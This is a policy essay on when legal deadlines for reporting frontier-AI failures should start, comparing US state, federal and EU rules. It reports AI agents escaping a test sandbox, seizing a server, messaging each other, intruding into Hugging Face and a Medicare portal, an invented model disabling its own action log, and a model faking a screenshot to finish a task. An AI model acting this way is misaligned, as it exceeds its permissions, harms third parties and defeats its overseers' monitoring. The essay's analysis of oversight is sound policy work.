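# When the Deadline for Reporting an AI Failure Should Start

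## What starts a reporting clock, and what AI laws now say

Incident-reporting laws require a company to report certain failures to a public authority within a fixed time. Makers of drugs and aircraft have been subject to such laws for decades. Legislators are now writing them for frontier AI, meaning the largest general-purpose models. The American laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has its own rules, and a federal bill is before the US Congress.

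Each of these gives developers 15 days, 72 hours, or 24 hours to report, but the due date also depends on when that period starts. A *reporting clock* therefore has two parts, the period within which a report is due and the event that starts it.

Drafters have three serious options for that event. The clock can start when the developer actually discovers the failure (an *actual-knowledge clock*), or when the developer knew or, with reasonable diligence, would have known about it (a *constructive-knowledge clock*). The third option keeps the actual-knowledge clock and adds a *search duty*, a separate legal duty to test, monitor and review. The developer owes this duty whether or not any fault exists, and outside auditors check compliance.

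### Five dates in the life of a failure

In an invented case, a developer finishes training a model on 2 March, and the training has left the model with a tendency to switch off the log of its own actions when a task goes badly. Nobody at the company knows. On 10 April, during internal use, the model does this for the first time and leaves a gap in the log. An engineer notices the gap on 20 May. On 15 June the company's safety committee concludes that the law requires the company to report the event, and the company does so on 18 June.

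So the failure arises, leaves a trace, meets someone's eye, gets a legal label and reaches the authorities, on five different days. Legislators could hang a 15-day clock on any of the first four:

- From the day the fault arose, the report was due on 17 March and came 93 days late.
- From the day of the trace, it was due on 25 April and came 54 days late.
- From the day the engineer saw the gap, it was due on 4 June and came 14 days late.
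- From the day the committee reached its conclusion, it was due on 30 June and came 12 days early.

The date of a report can also start the clock for the company's next obligation. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a developer with an unresolved incident must send intermediate reports at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

A constructive-knowledge clock starts on a different day from any of these, the day on which a reasonably diligent developer would have found the fault. This is the *constructive discovery date*. Suppose competent developers review logs of this kind once a week. One of them would have seen the gap by 17 April, which makes the report due on 2 May and 47 days late. The company's records won't identify the constructive discovery date, because nothing happened that day, so somebody has to reconstruct it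 afterwards. The date can also fall before the trace. If a competent tester would have provoked the behaviour in March, the constructive discovery date is in March, before the model had done anything wrong in ordinary use.

### Knowing, believing and looking

*Actual knowledge* means that the company in fact knows. A company knows things only through people, so it matters whose knowledge counts. *Imputed knowledge* is knowledge held by an employee or agent that the law treats as the company's own. In the invented case, whether the company counts as knowing between 20 May and 15 June depends on whether the engineer's knowledge is imputed to it.

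*Constructive knowledge* is a legal fiction under which a court treats a company as knowing what it would have learned through *reasonable diligence*. Reasonable diligence is the care in looking for faults that the law expects of a competent developer in the same position. The test is objective, so a company can fail it even if it sincerely believed its model was fine.

A company has a *reasonable belief* that an incident has occurred when the facts it already has would lead a sensible person to think so, even if they fall short of certainty. A reasonable-belief trigger stops a company that has such facts from waiting for proof, but it doesn't cover a company that never gathered them. Constructive knowledge is easy to confuse with reasonable belief because it also depends on what a sensible person would do, but a constructive-knowledge trigger covers both companies. Most of the disagreement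 over reporting clocks is about whether the trigger should cover a company that never gathered the facts.

### Faults that nobody wrote

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the instructions, and a fault is usually a wrong or missing instruction that a colleague can find by reading the code carefully. A frontier model's behaviour depends instead on its weights, a very large collection of numbers that no engineer picks individually. Training sets these numbers by running the model on examples and tasks, scoring the results, adjusting the numbers to improve the score, and repeating. It therefore strengthens whatever happens to score well, including behaviour that nobody intended to reward. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount an example from the evaluation group METR in which a model asked to update a web app took a screenshot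 of a fake version of the app instead, though no programmer had written an instruction to do so.

Developers also can't find the fault by inspecting the model's weights, because no single number stands for "fake the screenshot". Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but with present tools they can't certify that a given behaviour is absent. A model of this kind is an *opaque learned system*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and nobody can identify its faults by reading its code or weights. Developers can instead run the model on many inputs and watch what it does. A behaviour that appears only with an unusual prompt, a particular tool or a very long task may be present from the end of training and go unnoticed for months. A clock that started when the fault arose would often run out before anybody could have known about the fault, which is presumably why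 no legislature has chosen such a clock for AI.

### The rules side by side

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a comparison of the state and European rules, last updated on 28 July 2026. The wording of the triggers comes from more direct sources: Counsel Stack's copy of the California section, the law firm Wiley's quotations from New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The starting event under the European code comes from The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

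| Rule | What starts the clock | Period | Who receives the report | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "discovering the critical safety incident" | 15 days | California Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53, imminent danger | Discovering that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 1 January 2026 | As above |
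| New York RAISE Act, as amended | A determination that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours (24 hours for imminent danger) | New office in the Department of Financial Services; for imminent danger, also law enforcement or a public safety agency | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | METR's comparison does not quote the trigger | 72 hours (24 hours for imminent danger) | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Similar to California's, according to METR |
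| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" | 72 hours (24 hours for imminent danger) | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for imminent danger, law enforcement | Not law | $1 million per violation, each day counting separately |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The provider becomes aware | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | European AI Office and national authorities | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

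Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't set a deadline in days. The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, does. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. A developer that hasn't signed, such as Meta, must show the authorities another adequate way of complying.

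Article 73 of the same Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident once they establish that the system caused it, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The 15 days can therefore start when a customer, rather than the provider, learns of the incident. Shorter limits apply to deaths and to critical infrastructure.

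### Where each trigger falls

Every trigger quoted in the table depends on what the developer, or in Article 73 perhaps its customer, actually knows, so none of them is a constructive-knowledge clock. New York's wording comes closest, but the developer must still have *learned* the facts, and only the step from the facts to the conclusion is objective. If the engineer in the invented case had never opened the log, New York's clock would never have started.

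California's clock starts with "discovering" a "critical safety incident", a legal category with several elements. The reporting section does not settle whether discovery happens when someone at the company sees the event or when the company realises that the event belongs to the category. For the invented company, the first reading starts the clock on 4 June and the second on 30 June, so its report on 18 June is either two weeks late or comfortably early.

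New York's drafters dealt with this by naming both moments, which created a smaller problem. A developer must report within 72 hours of a determination *or* within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief. Suppose a colleague of the engineer deliberately reproduces the behaviour on 28 May, and this is enough to support a reasonable belief. The report is then due on 31 May under the reasonable-belief test and on 18 June under the determination test. A developer's lawyer could argue that meeting either deadline is enough. That seems the worse reading, because a formal determination will nearly always come after the facts that justify it, so the words about reasonable belief would have no practical effect. The federal bill avoids the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

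In New York and in the federal bill, the ordinary clock starts at reasonable belief, but the 24-hour clock for imminent danger starts when the developer "discovers" something. This may be an oversight. Read literally, the rules give three days to a developer with strong but incomplete evidence of an incident that is about to kill someone, and the 24 hours begin only when the evidence is firmer. In California and New York, the 24 hours run from discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk, while in the federal bill they run from discovering the incident itself, provided that it poses such a risk. A company that finds an incident on a Monday and recognizes the danger on Thursday has until Friday to report it in California, but under the bill would have had until Tuesday.

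Even professionals can easily blur the difference between an event and its discovery. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing in the California Assembly, stated in its synopsis that developers must report "within 15 days of the incident". Its list of the bill's provisions, further down, starts the period at discovery, as the statute does. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* sets out both of New York's triggers correctly but, when comparing the two states, describes a window of "72 hours following a critical safety incident". These are errors of summary and shouldn't be read as interpretations of the law. But the rule in the synopsis would have been far harsher than the actual one. On the invented facts, it would have made the report due on 25 April, 25 days before anyone at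 the company had looked at the log.

The form that developers fill in has a more practical weakness. California and New York require the same four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither state requires the date of discovery, which determines whether a report is on time. An official who receives a report on 18 June about an event of 10 April cannot tell from those items whether the developer found out in April and kept quiet or found out the week before. The federal bill also omits the discovery date, but it allows the Under Secretary to add items by regulation, and New York's new office can impose further reporting requirements, so either could fix the omission by adding one line.

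The starting event can also affect the size of the penalty. Under SB 53, the maximum fine for a late report is $1 million however late it is, if one late report is one violation. According to METR, the fine applies only to *large* developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, even though smaller frontier developers must also report. Wiley describes New York's penalties in the same way. The federal bill exposes every frontier developer to penalties and counts each day of a continuing violation separately, so the maximum fine depends on when the clock starts. If the facts of 28 May supported a reasonable belief, the company's report was 18 days late and the maximum is $18 million. If the bill used a constructive discovery date of 17 April, which it does not, the same conduct would result in a 59-day delay and a maximum of $59 million.

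Some reporting duties fall due on a schedule, so no discovery or other event has to start the clock. The California and New York laws require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The federal bill has a similar provision. These duties cover only the assessments that a developer chose to make, though. Arnold and Llerena point out that where the law sets no minimum for a risk assessment, a company that must report its assessments has a reason to make fewer or weaker ones.

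### Which events count

A reporting clock never starts for an event outside the legal category, however well the developer knows about it. California, New York and Illinois all use the term *critical safety incident*, and Arnold and Llerena report that the three define it identically. It covers four things:

- access to a model's weights, or their alteration or removal, without authorisation and with death or bodily injury as the result
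- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring that behaviour out, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

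Three of the four events require actual harm. An earlier version of the bill covered some of them before anyone was hurt, and the Assembly committee's analysis lists the harm requirement among the changes the bill's author accepted in response to opposition.

For those three categories, the harm requirement means that a developer has to discover both the injury or damage and the model's part in it. A developer that finds a dangerous fault before it causes harm has no incident to report, so no clock starts. When someone is injured, the public will often learn of it without the developer's help, and the open question will be how early the developer connected the injury with its model.

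The deception category is the exception because it requires no injury. Late discovery is also most likely in this category, since the model gets around the monitoring that would have revealed the incident. An actual-knowledge clock is weakest here because it starts only when the developer learns of the incident, and the incident itself helps prevent that.

The category is narrow as well. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it to any state. Nobody was injured, which rules out three categories. The fourth requires deception, which the models may have used, but the word is hard to define for software, and on another view they simply used every available means to finish the task. The behavior must also occur outside a test designed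 to elicit it. That element is arguably met, because the test aimed to draw out hacking skill in a controlled setting, not an attack on a real company. The hardest element to satisfy is "materially increased catastrophic risk", because stealing test answers is so far from causing mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena also object more broadly that a developer often cannot tell whether an event shows deception or increased risk until it has investigated, even though the report was supposed to prompt the investigation. A reasonable-belief trigger helps a little by lowering the certainty the developer needs, but the developer must still reasonably believe that every element is present.

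The federal bill would cover more. Its definition includes loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to a model's weights, and neither requires an injury. It leaves "loss of control" undefined, so whether an escape from a test environment qualifies would depend on regulations or a court. A second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, but only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only for systems offered to third parties. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the event that prompted it, but the bill would probably not have covered that event.

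### Prospects for a federal clock

The FRONTIER Act is not close to becoming law in its present form. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July with six sponsors from both parties and referred to two House committees the same day. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. By 29 November, the sponsors were rewriting the bill and had not released the new text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then take control of both chambers, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).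 Obernolte's main partner on the bill, Lori Trahan, is a Democrat, so a successor seems likely, but it is unclear whether it would keep the reasonable-belief trigger.

The bill still matters for the state clocks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from July names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets of the bill's preemption clause. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on incident reporting. A later summary, released by Trahan on 19 November, changes this to a federal floor, under which more protective state laws would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. If the federal trigger stayed as it is, California's 15 days from discovery would look like the weaker rule on both the period and the starting event, and New York's rule would nearly match the federal one.

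### What OpenAI has promised on its own account

Much known AI misbehaviour falls outside the legal categories, and developers set their own terms for reporting it. In early September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had written roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web reports that the company had treated this as misalignment, more a research finding than a security incident. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such cases and promised a framework within weeks, then released a voluntary one for reporting misalignment on 16 September. The company had claimed that no clear standard existed. The Next Web thought this needed qualifying, since OpenAI had signed the European code, whose deadlines run from the moment of awareness. But the outlet agreed that agents filling an abandoned wiki with posts did not fit cleanly into any of the code's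 categories.

A voluntary commitment like this does not by itself start a legal clock. But the state laws require each large developer to publish a frontier AI framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. METR notes that the commitments in that framework are legally binding, with fines for breaking them. A reporting deadline would therefore be legally binding if OpenAI wrote it into its published framework, but might not be if it appeared only in a separate policy.

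OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already divides the handling of critical safety incidents into three stages: detection and triage; investigation, mitigation and response; and external reporting. These roughly match the days when someone sees a trace, the company reaches a conclusion and the report goes out. A company that logs the date of each stage will have most of what a regulator needs to check an actual-knowledge clock, but no record of the day when it should have looked.

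## What developers knew, and when, in the incidents of 2026

Developers rarely publish the dates on which their staff first noticed a problem, but OpenAI gave several in its August technical report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. We can use those dates to work out when a report would have been due under different rules for when the reporting deadline starts.

The affair is easier to follow as two events. In the *escape*, agents (models that work through long tasks on their own, using software tools) got out of the isolated environment where OpenAI kept them, reached the internet and took control of a server inside the company. In the *intrusion*, agents entered Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. People at OpenAI saw signs of the escape more than six weeks before the intrusion began, but nobody there traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents until a week after it ended.

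### Who noticed the escape

OpenAI runs its tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited or no internet access. By 26 May, agents had found an unauthorised way onto the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a shared server, as well as internet access that the sandbox was supposed to prevent.

On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about traffic inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the traffic to agents taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and found that the agents were using a shared server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

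The server failed late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. On 5 July responders investigated, found signs that agents had gained administrator-level control of the server, opened a security incident and took the server offline. OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Responders had by then known about the message board for eight days, but by the company's account, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not yet know about it or see why the agents' communication mattered.

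On 8 July agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt server. Another alert on 19 July led responders to start shutting down the tests. OpenAI handled the matter company-wide from 20 July, once responders had found the link with Hugging Face.

Only OpenAI's own account supports the early dates. The company asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, but their brief covered only 7 to 13 July, which excluded everything that staff saw in May, in June and on 5 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An earlier Reuters story, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, published in The Straits Times, quoted unnamed sources who described strange behaviour before the intrusion, including notes that an agent had apparently left for later versions of itself. Reuters could not establish whether those cases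 were connected with the July events, and OpenAI said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any. Still, a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on, so if the May date is wrong, the true date is more likely to be earlier than later.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. It says the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it could take specialists from several teams. The company is now drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Under such a rule, the May observation might well have reached the company's leaders within days.

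### When a report on the escape would have been due

The table below shows when a report on the escape would have been due, counting from each of four starting dates and using the two reporting periods most common in American laws and bills. These deadlines are only illustrative, because New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force and the escape probably fell outside California's definition of a critical safety incident.

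| What starts the clock | Date | Due after 72 hours | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An internal team sees unauthorised internet access | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Responders trace activity inside the network to a test | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Responders find that agents have taken over the server | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI handles the matter company-wide | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

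The choice of starting date changes the deadline by up to 55 days, while the length of the reporting period changes it by 12. OpenAI made its public announcement on 21 July. If that had counted as the report, it would have been 53 days late under the strictest combination of starting date and period in the table, and 14 days early under the most lenient.

The 12 days still matter, because the intrusion began on 11 July. With a 72-hour deadline, an official would have received a report before the intrusion from any of the first three starting dates. With a 15-day deadline, only the May date would have been early enough. It is hard to know whether the official would have done anything useful with the report, particularly in the three days between 8 and 11 July.

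It makes little difference whether the deadline for reporting the escape starts from actual or constructive knowledge. Somebody at OpenAI saw the unauthorised internet access at about the time it began, so even a perfectly diligent developer could hardly have discovered it much earlier. An agent had tried to reach the internet on 8 May, but that attempt failed and so wasn't an escape. A dispute over the deadline would mostly be about whether what the team knew in May, or what the responders knew in June, counts as OpenAI's knowledge.

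OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the routes that responders then knew about, and the agents' access from 8 July came after the server had been rebuilt. A lawyer could therefore argue that the July escape was a new incident with its own reporting period. That period would start with the alert of 19 July at the earliest, rather than the observation in May, making a report due on 22 July or 3 August. A drafter could close this gap by defining related events as one incident, but would then also need to require updates from a developer that had reported in May. The European code's four-weekly reports on unresolved incidents are one model for that.

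### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says nothing at the time suggested a link to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. They contacted Hugging Face, which confirmed that an attacker had taken two of them. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

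Reuters' sources put the first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face on or around 20 July. They may have meant the first contact about OpenAI's part in the hack, which would fit the customer enquiry of 17 July. The same sources said that Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI got in touch.

So the lag before discovery was nine days, counting from 11 July, and OpenAI told Hugging Face the day it made the connection. Under a 72-hour actual-knowledge clock, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report and would have met the deadline comfortably. But the report would have reached the authorities about ten days after the intrusion ended and a week after the victim published the news, so its main value would have been in naming the attacker.

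A reasonable-belief trigger might have started the clock sooner, though by three days at most. According to Reuters, Hugging Face's announcement blamed "an autonomous AI agent system", and responders at OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had seized a server in their own network. Somebody who knew both facts on 17 July might have suspected a connection, but it is unclear whether anybody knew both.

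Under a constructive-knowledge rule, the deadline could have started running during the intrusion itself. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure what the models could do, and it now says those safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. That claim raises the question of whether re-running monitors over stored logs can establish a discovery date. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that another reason for the delay was that the company often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. A court applying a reasonable-diligence test would have to decide whether that difficulty excuses the delay or is itself a failure of diligence.

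### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a figure that runs from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. The gap is 83 days if both events are dated in Australian time.

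The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of correspondence in parliament, and according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August. That date splits the 84 days into about 55 in which, by the company's account, it did not know about the incident, and about 29 in which it knew but had not told the agency. The split is approximate because OpenAI says only that it learned in August, and 12 August is the latest possible date. If it learned on 1 August, the two periods were 44 and 40 days.

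An actual-knowledge clock limits only the second lag. Starting from 12 August, a 72-hour period would have ended on 15 August and a 15-day period on 27 August, so the email would have been 26 days late under the first and 14 days late under the second. Even if OpenAI had reported at the 72-hour deadline, Services Australia would have heard 58 days after the access. A legislature could shorten the reporting period further, but that would not reduce the first 55 days.

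Those 55 days ended when OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review of what its models had done. It had started the review after the Hugging Face affair, and it covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". No reporting deadline required the review. Without it, OpenAI would have had nothing to report and would have broken no rule under an actual-knowledge clock. A constructive-knowledge clock would start during the 55 days, but someone would have to decide on which day a competent developer would have found one agent's visit to one website in a record of that size.

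OpenAI called the work an internal evaluation and told Information Age that its models "took actions we did not intend" while looking up answers to questions about Australia (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). It found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, but the agent did obtain aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. Australian ministers described the impact as minor.

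OpenAI has been less clear about the 29 days. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, pointed out that Sam Altman, the chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and apparently did not mention the matter. The incident was also missing from the cases the company published on 16 September with its new framework for reporting misalignment. Tom's Hardware found a possible reason in the framework, which puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, with an initial notice "as soon as possible". That might explain the delay in publishing, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI delayed telling the victim. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Altman acknowledged that the company's protocols had fallen short.

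OpenAI was only partly to blame for the further delay after its email. The company wrote to a public inbox for security tips, which staff checked once a day, and the agency's security team didn't see the message until the afternoon of 11 September. The team confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. A reporting law usually names an office that must receive the report, and here that might have saved about a week.

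### How long other incidents stayed hidden

Google's and OpenAI's other cases are less well documented, but for some of them there is at least a rough date for each step.

| Incident | Began | Developer learned | Others learned who was responsible | Lag before discovery | Lag after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days | None |
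| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 55 days | About 29 days |
| Intrusions at other companies (Google) | May | July | Mid-September | 1 to 3 months | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Posts on a dormant wiki (OpenAI) | 24 May | Perhaps 21 June | 4 September | Perhaps 28 days | Perhaps 75 days |

The Google dates come from Hashim's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Google's models broke into other companies' systems in May, and Google found out in July but didn't disclose it until the newspaper published the story in September. Hashim does not mention whether Google privately warned the affected companies before September. If it did, the second lag was shorter than the table shows.

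The date OpenAI discovered its agents' posts on the wiki is an inference from network records. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reconstructed the deleted posts and published them on 4 September. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), addresses on OpenAI's network in San Francisco first appeared on the site on 21 June, browsing as a person would, and the agents' editing stopped the next day. The timing suggests that an employee found the posts and somebody then stopped the agents. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and agents could in principle browse like people too. The example is still useful for enforcement because outsiders may be able to date a developer's knowledge from traces its staff leave on other people's servers.

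OpenAI responded on 5 September, a day after the researchers published. It had seen the posts as another instance of misalignment that it had already documented in its research. Its habit of treating such behaviour as a research matter would explain a long delay after discovery, even if it had no wish to hide the episode, because an employee who sees an event as a research finding has no reason to think that the reporting deadline has started to run.

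Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems in incidents going back to April. The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest incident, but the dates alone do not establish when the company found out.

Outsiders were also the first to report the longest-running case. On 23 September the research organisation Transluce published evidence, summarised by Hashim, that OpenAI agents had tried to break into several more websites. The activity began as early as 6 March and continued until at least 16 September, a span of 194 days. An actual-knowledge clock would not have started during that time if OpenAI didn't know about the activity, and outsiders would need the company's internal records to prove that it knew.

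These cases are a poor sample for estimating typical lags. They include only incidents that a victim, a journalist, an outside researcher or the developer itself eventually found, so those with the longest lags are the most likely to be missing. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had sent notices about misaligned activity to 100 outside organisations. The public knows the dates for only a handful of them.

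### What the authorities did next

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and subpoenaed the company at the start of October. Duball reported on 2 October that the subpoena demanded more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta said his office wanted to determine whether developers had failed in their responsibility to keep models from carrying out cyberattacks. He did not mention late reporting. The subpoena does not establish liability, but if it covers internal messages from May and June, Bonta's office could check the dates that OpenAI left out of METR's and Redwood's brief.

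The Medicare case exposed Australia's lack of any reporting duty. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, a parliamentary committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could shorten both the time it takes to discover an incident and the time it then takes to report it, but only if they had the access and staff to search the companies' records.

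The government's own rapid review finished in November, and on 10 November Albanese announced that he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He told reporters that they included mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, but the published wording is weaker. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government released the recommendations without the findings behind them, so the public can't see what the reviewers concluded about the 84 days.

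EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that no new duty exists yet. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, together with a regulator that could impose significant penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* adds that companies that report promptly would probably receive some protection from those penalties, and that the length of the reporting period is still unclear. The phrase "time-bound" also does not specify what would start that period. If the bill follows the American laws and starts the period at discovery, a developer in OpenAI's position would have to send its email in August instead of September, but it could still take until August to discover the incident.

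## The case for starting the clock at actual discovery

An actual-knowledge clock can still be seen as the right one for a reporting law even though it sets no deadline for discovering an incident. On this view, a reporting deadline governs how quickly a company reports what it knows. If a legislature also wants companies to discover incidents sooner, it should require that directly.

The basic argument is that a company cannot report what it does not know. If a constructive-knowledge clock had put OpenAI's deadline for the Medicare incident in early July, the company could not have met it, because by its own account nobody there knew about the access. More searching in June might have helped, but a reporting deadline does not specify which logs a developer should read or how often.

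Actual discovery also tends to leave a record. When a monitor raises an alert or an engineer opens a ticket, the software records the time, which is why OpenAI could date its alerts to 27 June and 19 July. To establish a constructive discovery date, each side would have to hire experts to reconstruct what a competent developer would have done. However, the California and New York forms reduce this advantage because they don't ask for the date of discovery.

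Another argument is fair notice, the principle that people must be able to tell in advance what the law will punish. A developer can work out an actual-knowledge deadline by adding 72 hours to the time on an alert. Under a constructive-knowledge clock, it has to guess how a court will later judge its testing, when the court already knows where the fault was. In the invented case of the missing log entries, one expert might testify that weekly reviews would have revealed the gap by 17 April, and another that a good tester would have provoked the behaviour by 16 March. Under the federal bill's daily fines, moving the date from April to March would raise the maximum from $59 million to $91 million for identical conduct. Courts often apply standards of reasonableness, in negligence cases for example, so fair notice doesn't rule out constructive knowledge altogether, but it is a stronger objection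 to daily fines that run from a date nobody could have identified at the time.

Under a constructive-knowledge clock, investigators would also have to worry that their findings could be used against the company. OpenAI conceded in its August report that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the signals. That concession would have been evidence of a missed deadline, and the company's lawyers would probably have wanted to remove it. Engineers' candid reviews of their own mistakes are useful to everyone else who runs similar systems, so discouraging them seems like a real harm, although ordinary lawsuits already do this to some extent.

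### What the industry has argued

Companies and trade associations have rarely made these arguments about AI reporting clocks, probably because the main American bills contained no constructive-knowledge clock to oppose. Most of their objections concern liability, audits and the definition of an incident.

The California Chamber of Commerce came closest to objecting to the trigger when it opposed SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53 (CalChamber, 2024). SB 1047 would have required a report once a developer learned of a safety incident, or learned facts that would lead to a reasonable belief that one had occurred. CalChamber called the reporting rules vague, but its example concerned the definition of an incident. The bill counted certain "unsafe behavior" by a model as an incident without defining "unsafe", "leaving developers to guess if they must report".

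CalChamber also complained that developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, would have to monitor everything that other people did with them. The AI Alliance, an association whose members include IBM and Meta, called a similar combination of downstream monitoring and 72-hour reporting in New York's RAISE bill "infeasible in the open source context". This complaint is stronger against constructive knowledge than against a clock based on what the developer has learned. A developer that only has to report what it learns can wait for news to arrive, but if a court will ask what it would have learned with diligence, it may have to look for failures on computers it does not control.

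On fair notice, Hedger (2025) wrote in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, on behalf of the trade association NetChoice, that standards such as "reasonable protections" were "perilously ambiguous" for a technology with so many uses. He was criticizing the bill's safety duties, not its reporting deadline, but anyone who finds "reasonable protections" too vague will presumably think the same of "reasonable diligence". The AI Alliance argued in a letter quoted in IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* that the bill's paperwork "would distract from existing risk identification and mitigation efforts".

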